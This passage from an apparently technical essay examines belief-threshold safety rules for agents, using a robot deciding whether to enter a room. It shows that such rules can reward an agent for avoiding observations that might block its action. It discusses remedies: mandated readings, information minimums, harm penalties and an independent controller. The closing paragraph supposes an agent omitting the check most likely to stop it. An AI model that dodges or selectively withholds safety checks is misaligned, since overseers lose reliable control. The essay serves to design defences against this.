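A test by Scarbro and Mangal shows how this could mislead a developer. In a task where a robot must cross a grid without hitting anything or running out of fuel, a shield that used only the latest observation completed 97 percent of runs at θ = 0.5 and failed in 3 percent. A shield that used every observation so far completed 62 percent at the same threshold, failed in 0.5 percent and got stuck in the rest. A developer who ranked the shields by completed runs would choose the first. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the incentive, because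 the first shield also assumes that all states are equally likely before each observation.

The knowledge rule doesn't reward ignorance in this way. For a fact that doesn't change, such as whether a room is empty now, new observations can only remove possibilities, so an agent that remembers everything never loses its knowledge. A rule over a retained set would share this property if the agent never restored a discarded possibility. But then a robot that had discarded "occupied" after one "empty" reading would ignore the next reading, whatever it was, and enter with a belief of 0.68. SafeCommit rebuilds its set after every probe, which is safer, but it stops probing as soon as an action has a certificate.

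### Making the agent look

The simplest remedy is to require particular observations before the action:

does(enter) → (two readings taken) and β(empty) ≥ 0.95

This cuts the robot's chance of a collision from 0.020 to 0.002, and its chance of entering from 0.780 to 0.724. An inspector can easily check in a log whether the robot took both readings. The specification also has to name the sensor, or the robot could take both readings with a bad one. It also needs an exception for emergencies, since a robot on its way to close a leaking gas valve may not have time for a second reading.

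Raising θ to 0.99 would also force the robot to take a second reading, but the incentive to avoid another reading would return one step later. After two "empty" readings, a third reading of "occupied" would lower the robot's belief to 0.953, below the threshold, and it would no longer be permitted to act.

Designers can't list the right checks for every action of a general-purpose agent, but they could require it to gather a minimum amount of information before acting. The planner in *Simplified Continuous High Dimensional Belief Space Planning with Adaptive Probabilistic Belief-dependent Constraints* can reject a plan unless its observations are likely to yield enough information in total. One reading at the door yields an average of 0.44 bits of information about the room, and two together yield 0.59, where one bit is the information from a fair coin toss. A minimum of half a bit would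 therefore require a second reading. The requirement has to count only information about whether the action is safe, or an agent could meet it by gathering irrelevant information.

Another approach is to keep the threshold and also give harm a negative value in the agent's objective. If a safe entry is worth 1 and a collision is worth −19, one reading gives the robot an expected value of 0.76 − 19 × 0.02 = 0.38 per door. If it takes a second reading whenever the first is "empty", the expected value is 0.722 − 19 × 0.002 = 0.684. The robot would then choose to look again on its own, as long as a reading reduced the value by less than about 0.39. This works in situations that nobody foresaw, but only if the agent gives collisions that weight, which is hard to verify for a language model.

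When an agent's motives are in doubt, a separate controller should decide which observations to make. SafeCommit's controller selects the probe, but the agent proposes the candidates and supplies the evidence it used, so the agent could leave out the check most likely to stop it. A stricter design would give the controller its own list of checks for each class of action. Before every irreversible step, the controller would run the checks that take little time or compute, even when the agent's evidence already meets the threshold.
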